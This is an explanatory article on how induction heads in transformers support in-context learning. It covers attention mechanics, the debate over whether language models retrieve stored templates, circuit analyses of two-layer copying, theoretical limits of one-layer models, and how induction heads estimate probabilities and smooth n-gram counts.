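# Induction heads and the algorithms behind in-context learning

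## In-context learning and the claim that language models retrieve templates

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to pick up a pattern or a task from its prompt, without any change to the model. Given a few worked examples of an invented task and a new case to solve, a model can often give the right answer, even though no one trained it on that task. The ability drew wide attention with OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020, and researchers have since tried to find out how it works. Some have traced circuits in trained models, including induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the model more likely to predict whatever followed it. Others have argued that models carry out something close to a standard learning algorithm as they process a prompt.

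These findings have become part of a broader argument over what language models do when they answer a question. According to the retrieval account, a model fetches and blends patterns or small programs stored from its training data. A circuit that can copy sequences absent from the training data seems to be evidence against this account. How strong that evidence is depends on what the model is supposed to have stored, and the account's proponents have had different things in mind.

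### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Older models typically have a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. To generate text, a program picks a token using the model's probabilities, appends it to the prompt and runs the model again. The weights don't change during generation.

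Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector, so later layers can use what earlier ones contributed. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

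A layer has two kinds of component. Multilayer perceptrons process each position separately, multiplying its vector by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function and multiplying the result by another matrix. Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Nothing else in the network does this, so most attempts to explain in-context learning start with attention heads.

A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. The query represents what kind of information would be useful at the current position, the key represents what kind of information a position contains, and the value is the information that the head will copy. The head scores each position so far, including the current one, by taking the dot product of the current query and that position's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries)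 and scaling it. The softmax function turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, so position i, with score sᵢ, gets exp(sᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(s) over all these positions. The head then mixes the values in those proportions, passes the mixture through one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.

After the text "Paintings in Rome", the next word should be "are", not "is". If each word is one token and a head at "Rome" has a query that matches plural subjects, the three words might score 2, 0 and 1. The exponentials of these scores are about 7.4, 1 and 2.7, so the head draws 67% of its mixture from "Paintings", 9% from "in" and 24% from "Rome". The vector at "Rome" then encodes that the subject is plural, and a later multilayer perceptron can use this to raise the score of "are".

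The matrices in an attention head are fixed after training, but how much attention the head gives each token depends on the text. The same network can therefore route information differently for every prompt, and most in-context learning depends on this.

### Two senses of in-context learning

From here on, in-context learning means any use of earlier tokens in the prompt to improve later predictions while the weights stay fixed. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) points out that this covers two things that researchers measure quite differently.

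One meaning of "in-context learning", which the GPT-3 work made popular, is few-shot learning. The prompt holds several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, and the experimenter counts how often the model completes a new example correctly.

The other is falling loss. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token: a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one of 1% gives 4.6. Averaged over many texts, loss is lower at late positions than at early ones, because the model has more context to predict from. By page ten of a novel, for example, the characters' names have already appeared and are easier to predict. Olsson and colleagues measured this drop as the difference between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th, in texts of 512 tokens. They call the two positions somewhat arbitrary, but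 other choices did not change their conclusions. The language and the kind of document are usually clear by the 50th token, so the difference mostly reflects what the model gains after that.

Olsson and colleagues preferred the loss measure because it requires no choice of task, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of improvement. A model could lower its loss a good deal by repeating names and phrases and still be poor at learning a task from examples, so a mechanism that explains falling loss may not explain few-shot learning.

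Researchers also disagree about the word "learning". Some call the phenomenon "metalearning", but Olsson and colleagues object that this suggests a model acquires a new ability from the prompt, when it may only be "locating" one it already had. Translation is the easiest example to explain as locating. A model trained on the web has already processed a lot of French, and three word pairs in a prompt can hardly teach it the language, but they can indicate that the task is translation.

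*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) gives a harder case, the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a language model completes with 12. The examples follow the rule a + b + 1. In ordinary text the most likely continuation of "8 + 3 =" is surely 11, so the model must have taken something from the examples. But it may not have learned a new operation, since addition and adding one are both familiar and the examples may only have selected the combination. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues favour a similar reading, which they call "context-directed extrapolation", in which the model uses the prompt to select relevant knowledge from training and then extrapolates from it. They cite other researchers' tests in which models did worse on unfamiliar variants of familiar tasks, such as arithmetic in base nine, though still better than chance. It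 is hard to show that a given task was new to a commercial model, because developers often keep their training data confidential.

### The retrieval account in its proponents' words

François Chollet, who created the Keras deep learning library and the ARC series of reasoning benchmarks, gave a vivid version of this account in 2023. His essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* starts from word2vec, a system that Google researchers built in 2013 to assign a vector to each word. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", so a single direction in the space worked as a function from male nouns to female ones. Chollet proposes that large language models contain millions of similar but far more complicated functions, which he calls "vector programs". For example, one might rewrite a poem in the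 style of Shakespeare.

On this view, a language model is like a database that stores programs as well as facts. It is also continuous, so a query can fall between stored items and return a blend of them. Blending lets the model return things nobody put in, but it is also why some of its output is wrong. A prompt both selects a program and supplies its inputs. In "rewrite the following poem in the style of Shakespeare", the words "rewrite … in the style of" are the key that selects the program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are the inputs. A slightly different wording selects a slightly different program, which would explain why rephrasing a prompt can change the quality of the answer.

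Chollet presents this as one of several useful mental models. The essay simplifies attention by describing heads as combining tokens whose vectors are already close together. But queries and keys are computed with different matrices, so a head can learn to connect tokens that are related only by their places in a pattern.

Chollet has put the claim more sharply elsewhere. In a statement reproduced in the forum post *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, he describes one thing that people call reasoning as "memorizing & retrieving program templates" for known tasks. He also says that language models cannot adapt to novelty beyond what they know unless someone runs them in a search loop or lets them adapt while they work on a task. By 2025, this exception covered much of the field. The Decoder reported that in a talk that year, Chollet described 2024 as the turning point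 towards systems that modify their own state during a task. He contrasted them with static models such as GPT-4.5, which scored only about 10% on the original ARC puzzles. The abstract of another of his talks, *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), opens with the claim that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

In March 2026 Chollet launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. In Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, Chollet said that current models did badly at the games because they are "reliant on memorization and retrieval" and have very little ability to recombine what they know when they meet something new. The scores at the time were consistent with this explanation. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026)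 reports that the best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% by July. A score of 100% means solving every level with no more actions than a first-time human player.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 then rose sharply. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry only its own notes from one move to the next, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its internal reasoning state. The foundation's testers observed that the model turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used them to plan. By December a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with preserved state, and Claude Fable 5.2 led the notes-only ranking at 81.2% (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). Chollet's remark that models are lost in games they have never played was out of date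 within six months. The older, narrower claim, about a model that answers without any search or adaptation, is harder to test this way because these systems produce long stretches of working text before they act.

Subbarao Kambhampati, who works on automated planning at Arizona State University, came to a similar view by testing language models on planning problems. His 2023 column for *Communications of the ACM* describes what the models do as "universal approximate retrieval". One test used Blocksworld, a classic planning problem in which the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. GPT-4 solved about 30% of the problems. Kambhampati's group then replaced the names of the objects and actions with unrelated ones and kept the logic the same. GPT-4's performance collapsed, while ordinary planning software, which doesn't depend on what the names mean, was unaffected. Kambhampati concluded that GPT-4's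 earlier successes had come from resemblance to plans in the training data.

Reasoning models, language models trained further to write out long intermediate text before answering, complicated this result when they arrived in late 2024. Renaming still lowered their accuracy greatly, but they could solve many of the renamed problems. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. DeepSeek's R1 solved 97% and 42.6%, respectively. GPT-4 had solved only one renamed problem out of 600.

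Their explanation is that the extra training amounts to "compiling reasoning into retrieval". The model generates many attempts at a problem, an automatic checker finds those that end in a correct answer, and training makes such attempts more likely. Afterwards, the model can produce in fewer tries what once took repeated guessing and checking. Kambhampati and colleagues wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models have moved beyond approximate retrieval. Calling the trained skill "retrieval" stretches the word a long way, because if a skill acquired through checked practice counts as retrieval, it is hard to name a trained skill that does not.

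Kambhampati still held this view in July 2026, two months after an OpenAI model had solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati placed approximate retrieval "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. On this hypothesis, the intermediate text helps because it adds material to the prompt that makes a correct answer easier to retrieve, whether or not the text describes actual reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagreed in the same article, saying that the company's model reasons as a human would. Bubeck also dismissed earlier negative results from Apple researchers as the product of a training quirk in models that are now obsolete.

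### Strings, slots and programs

"Retrieval" in these statements can mean at least three things, and a prompt made of random tokens helps to distinguish them. Suppose an experimenter draws 50 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 and then repeats them in the same order. No system can predict the first copy, but any system that can use the repetition can fully predict the second.

In the weakest version of the claim, a model stores strings, either actual sequences from its training data or counts of which token tends to follow which. Such a model should predict the second copy no better than the first. There are about 10²³⁵ possible sequences of 50 tokens, so the one in the prompt was almost certainly not in the training data. Short fragments of it may have been, but the tokens that followed them there are unrelated to the tokens that follow them in the prompt, and blending several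 stored strings would not help. The loss should stay at or above about 10.8, the value for a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens.

In a stronger version of the claim, the model stores templates with open slots. One might be "X Y … X", completed with Y, where X and Y can be any tokens. Swaminathan and colleagues have built a working model that fills slots this way. Such a model should do well on the second copy, because it needs only the arrangement from the template and can take the tokens from the prompt. It should fail on random tokens in an arrangement for which it has no template.

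Chollet's version, in which models store programs, is the most flexible. "Find the last occurrence of this token and output what came next" is a short program, so this version also predicts that the loss should drop sharply on the second copy. Distinguishing programs from templates with slots requires a different prompt, such as one that shows random lists followed by the same lists reversed. A program for reversing lists might handle both five items and nine, while a template for five would not work for nine. Programs can also compute answers that appear nowhere in the prompt, like the 12 in the addition example.

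Results on repeated random tokens can therefore be evidence against the claim that models retrieve stored strings, but not against the claim that they retrieve templates with slots or stored programs. The stored-program version is hard to test because, after almost any success, a defender can say that the model must have had a suitable program. It becomes testable only if it limits which programs a model has or how freely the model can combine them. Chollet's statements about weak recombination were an attempt to supply such a limit.

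### Content-independence

Much of the evidence in this dispute concerns whether a mechanism is content-independent, meaning that it applies the same operation whatever tokens or values fill the pattern, including ones that never appeared together in training. The standard example is the induction head. Olsson and colleagues write that its rule holds "regardless of what A and B are", where A is the repeated token and B is the token that followed its earlier occurrence. They define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, so that familiar word pairs cannot account for the result.

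Content independence comes in degrees. Some induction heads may specialise in certain kinds of token, and Olsson and colleagues measured a continuum between heads that follow the rule and heads that do not. Kambhampati's renamed planning problems can be read as a test of the same property in a whole model. A fully content-independent planner would score the same on the original and renamed problems. GPT-4 scored far lower on the renamed ones, and o1-preview kept a little over half of its score.

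Critics of the retrieval account see content-independence as evidence against it because retrieval seems to need something stored to match. If a mechanism works equally well on tokens that never appeared together in training, it cannot be finding its answer among stored combinations of those tokens. A defender can accept this and reply that the operation itself was learned in training, and that retrieving a template or a program means applying a stored operation to new material. Both could be right about the same circuit, since a model could store an operation without storing the combinations of tokens it applies to.

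## How two attention heads copy a sequence never seen before

The circuit behind an induction head is small enough to follow by hand. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked it out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using transformers with two layers and no multilayer perceptrons. They left out the perceptrons because they had made little progress in understanding them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still use the circuit as a case study in three chapters of *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks.

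### The circuit step by step

Suppose the prompt is "K7 Q2 M5 K7", where each item is a single token with no meaning. Q2 followed K7 the first time, so it is the natural prediction for the next token. The circuit that produces this prediction has two attention heads, one in an earlier layer than the other.

The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends to the previous position and copies that token's identity into the residual stream at the current position. The vector at Q2 then encodes both the current token, Q2, and the previous one, K7. Likewise, the vector at M5 also encodes Q2, and the vector at the second K7 also encodes M5. This added information need not overwrite the tokens' own identities, because the residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions and a head often writes to only 64 or 128 of them.

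The head in the later layer is the induction head. At the second K7, its query represents K7. The key at each position comes from the record of the previous token rather than from the token at that position, so the query matches the key at Q2. If this match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, the head places 98% of its attention on Q2.

The value, unlike the key, comes from Q2's own identity. The head adds it to the residual stream at the second K7, where it raises the score (or logit) of Q2 as the next token. The boost has to be large. If all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary had equal scores before the boost, adding 12 to Q2's score would raise its probability from 0.002% to about 76%.

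If a program now appends Q2 and runs the model again, the new query represents Q2 and matches the record at M5, so the model predicts M5. The circuit copies one token at a time, but repeating this step can reproduce a sequence of any length that fits in the prompt. When the current token has not appeared before, no record matches. Elhage and colleagues found that induction heads then attend to a special token at the start of the text and have almost no effect.

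### Where to attend and what to copy

Elhage and colleagues split every attention head into two parts that they could study separately. The query-key circuit determines how much attention each position gets. The output-value circuit determines how each attended position changes the prediction. In a one-layer model without multilayer perceptrons, each circuit amounts to a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table lists how strongly each current token attends to each earlier token, and the output-value table lists how much each attended token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

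Keeping the two circuits separate can cause errors. A head in a one-layer model might learn to attend from "in" or "at" back to "keep", because "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" are common phrases. But its output depends only on the word it attends to, so it raises the probability of both "mind" and "bay" in both cases, which also makes "keep … in bay" more likely. Elhage and colleagues call such three-token patterns skip-trigrams, and they often found such errors in the weights.

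With a second layer, a head can build its queries, keys or values from what an earlier head wrote. An induction head does this with its keys, which Elhage and colleagues call key composition, or K-composition. Let e(xⱼ) stand for the vector of the token at position j. Leaving aside scaling and positional information, a first-layer head at position i scores position j as

score(i, j) = e(xᵢ)ᵀ W e(xⱼ),

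where W combines the head's query and key matrices. For a simple induction head, the score is

score(i, j) = e(xᵢ)ᵀ W P e(xⱼ₋₁),

where P is the matrix that the previous-token head applies to a token when it copies it one position forward. The token at position j has dropped out of the formula and the token before it has taken its place. If the product WP gives a high score when the two tokens are the same and a low one otherwise, the head attends to whatever followed the earlier occurrence.

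The circuit can handle pairs of tokens that never appeared together in training because it matches and copies tokens separately. The query-key circuit compares the current K7 with the earlier K7 without using Q2, and the output-value circuit copies Q2 without using K7. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, but the circuit doesn't need to store any of them because it only has to recognise and copy individual tokens.

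Elhage and colleagues checked this account against the weights by computing eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only scales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If a matrix matches or copies tokens, it should map combinations of tokens to themselves with a positive factor, whereas a random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. This is good evidence but not proof, since a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some of the tokens it should copy. In a separate test, the heads attended to the expected positions in a random sequence repeated three times.

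Induction heads in trained models are more complicated than the minimal circuit. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind one of their diagrams. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens, not just the previous one.

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured how closely the heads in similar two-layer models follow the rule. The team replaced each head's actual attention with an idealised version and compared the result with removing the head. Exact attention to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution to lowering the loss. For the induction head, attention to exact matches of one token (or to the first token of the text) preserved about 65%. Including matches of two tokens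 in a row added another 10 percentage points. About a quarter of the induction head's contribution therefore came from attention that these simple rules do not describe.

A model can also produce the same behaviour with a different circuit, which Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of in GPT-2. The earlier head attends to a previous copy of the current token and fetches its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends there, so the earlier head supplies the query instead of the key. This circuit works only in models that put positional information into the residual stream, as GPT-2 does.

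### Why one ordinary layer falls short

In a one-layer model, the key at Q2 can depend only on Q2 and its position. No earlier head has recorded K7 there, so a query for K7 has nothing to match at Q2. The query could match the first K7 instead, but the value there represents K7 and carries no information about Q2.

A one-layer model can still copy in a cruder way, by attending to earlier tokens that often follow the current one in the training data. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied tokens. Such copying helps in ordinary text, where a name from earlier in a story is likely to come up again after "Mrs", but not with K7 and Q2 if nothing in the training data links them.

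Olsson and colleagues tested whether the missing record was the obstacle by supplying it directly. In what they call the "smeared key" architecture, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

new kⱼ = σ(α) kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) kⱼ₋₁.

Each head learns its own number α, which the function σ turns into a proportion between 0 and 1. When the proportion is close to 0, the key at Q2 is almost entirely the key of K7, while the value at Q2 still represents Q2, so one head can do the copying that otherwise takes two.

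With smeared keys, one-layer models developed the large drop in loss between early and late tokens that ordinary one-layer models never show. Two-layer models developed it earlier in training than they otherwise would. The explanation predicts both results, but smeared keys are available to every head and might help in other ways too. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and cautioned that larger models may have other mechanisms.

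The experiment leaves open whether an ordinary one-layer model could solve the task another way. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that it can on long sequences only if it is very large. In the paper's version of the task, the model must output, for every token, the token that followed its most recent earlier occurrence, or a blank if there was none. Model size here is the product of the number of heads, the dimension of the vectors and the number of bits of precision. For one layer, this product must grow at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. For two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay constant, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the length.

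The proof turns the task into a problem about sending messages. Alice has a list of k bits. Bob has a number between 1 and k and must work out the bit at that position from a single message from Alice. Alice doesn't know Bob's number, so her message must contain at least k bits.

Alice and Bob can solve this problem with a one-layer transformer that solves the induction task. They form a sequence from Alice's bits, with Bob putting a question mark before the bit he needs and a 0 before every other bit. The sequence ends with a second question mark, so the transformer must output the bit that followed the first question mark.

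In a single layer, the key and value at each position depend only on the symbol there and its position. Alice can therefore calculate the combined effect of all the bits on each head without knowing Bob's symbols. She sends Bob one average vector and one total weight per head, and he adds the effect of his own symbols and determines the answer. The message's length is roughly the number of heads times the dimension times the precision. It has to be at least k bits, so the model's size must grow with k.

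The argument fails for a model with a second layer. A previous-token head in the first layer writes Bob's symbols into the positions of Alice's bits, so Alice can no longer calculate the effect of her bits by herself. The argument fails for the same reason when the model uses smeared keys.

The theorem does not rule out a one-layer model that solves the task and is the size of those Olsson and colleagues trained. Their small models had 12 heads per layer, vectors of 768 numbers and room for 8,192 tokens. At 16 bits of precision, the product of heads, vector size and precision is about 147,000, well above the number of tokens. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that results of this type describe trade-offs and do not show that a given number of heads must fail at every dimension and precision. Training may still fail to find a one-layer solution.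 Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by other researchers who struggled to train one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

Two layers are also enough to match longer contexts, such as the last five tokens instead of the last one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a transformer with one head in each of two layers can do this for a context of any fixed length. Earlier constructions needed either a third layer or more heads for longer contexts. The new one relies on multilayer perceptrons and layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors between layers. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) proves, under an added assumption, that two layers with one head each cannot match four or more preceding tokens without multilayer perceptrons. The constructions show that suitable weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them.

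### The prefix-matching score

Tracing weights is much harder in large models, so researchers usually identify induction heads by their behaviour. The standard measure is the prefix-matching score, the average attention that a head gives to the token just after an earlier occurrence of the current one. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a sequence of s random tokens followed by the same tokens again, without the last. If A(a, b) is the attention that the head gives to position b from position a, then

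score = [A(s+1, 2) + A(s+2, 3) + … + A(2s−1, s)] / (s − 1).

Take s = 4 and the sequence "K7 Q2 M5 T9 K7 Q2 M5". The formula uses the attention from the second K7 to the first Q2, from the second Q2 to the first M5, and from the second M5 to T9. If these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the head scores 0.8. A head that spread its attention evenly would give 1/5, 1/6 and 1/7, for a score of 0.17. With 25 random tokens instead of four, it would score 0.03. A head that attended to the earlier copy of the same token would score 0 even though it had found the repetition, because its attention would be one position too early to copy the next token.

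The tokens are random, so a head cannot score well by relying on familiar word pairs, as the copying heads in one-layer models do. In one version of the test, Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged the scores over ten such sequences, leaving out the most and least common tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) specifies the cut as 4% of the vocabulary at each end, and *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses the same cut to test a model that handles both speech and text. A high score is therefore little evidence of how a head treats rare tokens.

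The prefix-matching score also measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues' definition of an induction head requires it to raise the logit of the attended token too, which they scored separately on a scale from −1 to 1. Three heads they examined in a model with 13 billion weights had prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94. The head with 0.85, which took part in translation, scored only 0.20 for copying. Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers process its output further.

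Tests on random tokens can identify both halves of the circuit in a model trained on ordinary text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of GPT-2 small, reports that the two strongest previous-token heads are in layers 2 and 4, and identifies two induction heads in layers 5 and 6. The circuit requires this order, but the order alone does not prove that these heads work together.

### How far the rule holds for any token

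Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025) directly tested Olsson and colleagues' claim that the rule applies "regardless of what A and B are" in *Illusion or Algorithm?* They gave language models sequences of random tokens in which an opening stretch recurred at the end, and counted how often the model ranked the correct next token first. They used Pythia, a family of open models with between 14 million and 12 billion weights, and several Llama models from Meta. Pythia models with at least 410 million weights were right 93% to 100% of the time, and the Llama models at least 99.7%. The three smallest Pythia models stayed below 8%. The high scores are strong evidence that models don't complete such sequences by recalling stored strings.

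Niu and colleagues then varied how common the tokens were. They had no direct counts, so they estimated rarity from each token's number in the vocabulary. A tokenizer adds the most frequent character sequences first, so tokens with higher numbers tend to be rarer. Accuracy fell as the numbers rose, with a correlation of −0.76 in the largest Pythia model. The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed early in training but did not close. Niu and colleagues concluded that this "directly refutes" Olsson and colleagues' claim.

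The result refutes the claim read literally, but it fits a circuit that handles each token separately and some of them badly. To copy a rare token, the model needs a vector for it that the query-key circuit can tell apart from others and that the output-value circuit can turn back into the same token. The model has few chances to learn to do either when the token rarely appears in training. This explanation is plausible but untested here, and it predicts failures on particular tokens, not on unfamiliar pairs. Random combinations of common words tested unfamiliar pairs fairly, and the Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters copied these with 98.6% to 99.9% accuracy. The copying rule seems to depend very little on how tokens are combined and more on which tokens they are.

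Models learn the copying operation during training. Şahin and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights in the usual way, and another on the same data but with no training signal at positions where copying from an earlier matching pair would give the right answer. After 5,000 training steps, the ordinary model completed 93.7% of repeated random sequences correctly, and the other completed 13.3%. When they instead removed the signal at the same number of random positions, accuracy was 93.5%, so the drop was not caused by losing training signal in general. Models evidently learn to copy arbitrary tokens because ordinary text contains so much repetition.

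Another test by Niu and colleagues shows that the one-token rule does not fully describe how whole models copy. They inserted different random tokens into the two copies of a sequence, but kept the last token before the answer the same in both. A head that matched only the current token would be unaffected, since that token still had the same successor. But the largest Pythia model's accuracy fell from 99.9% with no insertion to 84.4% with five inserted tokens and 70.7% with ten. The model must have used more of the preceding text than the rule requires. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that attention heads give a two-token match more than twice the attention of a one-token match.

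## How induction heads estimate probabilities and match similar items

Copying works well only when a token keeps the same successor. If "the" has appeared forty times in a document, perhaps thirty different words have followed it, and none is the obvious next word. An induction head attends equally to the word after each earlier "the", so it outputs a mixture that reflects how often each word occurred there. In principle, the circuit can therefore estimate probabilities as well as copy.

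### Counting what came next

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) tested this with Markov chains in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. A Markov chain moves at random between a fixed set of states, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. The researchers trained small transformers on chains with two or three states and drew new transition probabilities for every sequence. Memorising one chain's probabilities would not help with the next, so a model had to learn to estimate them from each sequence.

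The best estimate is known in this case. Suppose the current state has occurred N times before, and state j came next on c of those occasions. If there are s states and all transition probabilities were equally likely to begin with, then

P(next state is j) = (c + 1) / (N + s).

If there are three possible states and the current state has occurred ten times before, followed six times by state 1, three times by state 2 and once by state 3, plain counting gives probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The formula gives 54%, 31% and 15%, which are closer to even because there are only ten observations.

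Two-layer transformers without multilayer perceptrons came close to this optimum, but one-layer transformers did not. By the end of training, the two-layer models had formed the induction circuit, which divided its attention among all the matches.

The models learned this in stages. Their loss fell quickly, stayed almost level for a long time and then fell sharply again. On the plateau, their predictions were close to those made by counting how often each state had appeared, ignoring the order. This cruder strategy seems to have delayed learning the full one. When Edelman and colleagues trained models on chains where the overall counts carried no information, the models learned the full strategy much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

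Transformers with three heads in each layer also learned to predict from the last two states, after one more stage. Those with one head per layer only learned to predict from the last state. These one-head models had no multilayer perceptrons, which the known one-head constructions for longer contexts rely on.

### Longer contexts in artificial languages

In a Markov chain, the model can read the current state from the last token. In *In-Context Language Learning*, Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) used artificial languages in which the last token is not enough to identify the state. They generated each language from a random automaton, a machine that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol with each move. Each automaton had 4 to 12 states and up to 18 symbols, and the same symbol could lead to different states. Each prompt held 10 to 20 strings from one language, and the test languages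 did not appear in training.

The transformers seem to have used a simpler method than an ideal learner, which would identify the automaton that had produced the strings. In a model with eight layers and one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token, which lets the model record the last two tokens at every position. The head in layer 5 then attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current pair. Akyürek and colleagues call this an n-gram head, because an n-gram is a run of n tokens. It did not favour positions where the automaton had been in the same hidden state, though one might expect it to if the model had inferred the automaton.

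The predictions support the same conclusion. Akyürek and colleagues compared them using total variation distance, which is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two that don't overlap. A 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a simple model that counts what followed the last two tokens, 0.31 from those of a standard algorithm for inferring automata, and 0.36 from the true probabilities. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small neural network that received only the next-token frequencies after the last two tokens, after the last token and in the whole text, and learned how to combine them. So the transformer's predictions looked like a blend of counts over several context lengths, though similar outputs don't prove a similar computation. Akyürek and colleagues could also read from the transformers' internal vectors, with some accuracy, whether two positions shared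 a hidden state.

Longer matches help with ordinary text too. Akyürek and colleagues added fixed n-gram heads to a transformer with 340 million weights. These heads attended evenly to the tokens that had followed earlier exact matches of the last one, two or three tokens. They lowered the model's perplexity, the exponential of its average loss, by 6.7%, from 16.96 to 15.82. In another architecture, heads that matched only one token lowered perplexity by 0.7%, and heads that matched up to three lowered it by 2.6%. Models of this size evidently do not learn all the context matching that would improve their predictions.

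### Partial matches and pseudo-counts

Exact matches for long contexts are rare. A model that counts only what followed earlier occurrences of the last five tokens will often find no match, and if it finds one, it will give every other continuation a probability of zero. Older language models, which were essentially tables of counts, had the same problem. Their builders dealt with it by smoothing, which means moving some probability to continuations that the counts do not support.

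D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, proved that a two-layer induction circuit can smooth its estimates as well. In their construction, the first layer has k heads, and the i-th head copies the token i positions back, so every position holds a record of the k tokens before it. A single head in the second layer compares the last k tokens with the record at each earlier position. The score at that position rises by β₁ if the most recent tokens match, by β₂ if the second most recent match, and so on. Softmax exponentiates the score, so each additional match multiplies the attention that the position gets.

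The resulting probability of token m is

P(m) = [exp(κ)/|V| + Σ exp(β(M)) · N(M, m)] / [exp(κ) + Σ exp(β(M)) · N(M)].

Here M is a set of places in the context, such as "the most recent token only", and both sums run over all such sets, including the empty one. N(M) is the number of earlier positions whose records agree with the current context at the places in M and nowhere else. N(M, m) is the number of those positions that hold the token m. β(M) is the sum of the match weights β₁, β₂ and so on for the places in M, and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. κ is the score of the special token at the start of the text. If there is no such token, both terms containing κ disappear.

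Suppose the context is two tokens long, both match weights are 2 and there is no start token. The circuit compares the current context with ten earlier positions. One matches on both tokens and is followed by c. Four match on one token and are followed by b. Five match on neither and are followed by a. The full match has a weight of exp(4), or 54.6. Each half match has a weight of exp(2), or 7.4, for a total of 29.6. Each non-match has a weight of 1, for a total of 5. Dividing by the overall total of 89.2 gives probabilities of 61% for c, 33% for b and 6% for a.

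The result depends heavily on the match weight:

| Match weight per token | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 1 | 21% | 47% | 32% |
| 2 | 6% | 33% | 61% |
| 3 | 1% | 16% | 83% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 97% |

At a weight of 0, the head ignores the context and predicts from overall frequencies. At a weight of 1, the four half matches together outweigh the single full match, so b is the most likely token. The full match overtakes them when exp(β) exceeds 4, at a weight of about 1.39. With very large weights, only the full match counts and the head copies c, so literal copying is one extreme of a more general procedure.

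The start token has a different effect. In the construction, its value is spread evenly over the vocabulary, so attending to it adds the same amount to every token whatever the prompt says. With large match weights and a suitable κ, the formula turns into a classical method called add-alpha smoothing:

P(m) = (N(m) + α) / (N + α|V|),

where N is now the number of full matches and N(m) the number of those followed by m. The constant α is a pseudo-count, as though the model had seen every token α extra times in this context. If a, b and c are the whole vocabulary and α is 1, then c gets 50% in the example and the other two get 25% each. With α equal to 1, this is also the best estimate for the chains that Edelman and colleagues used.

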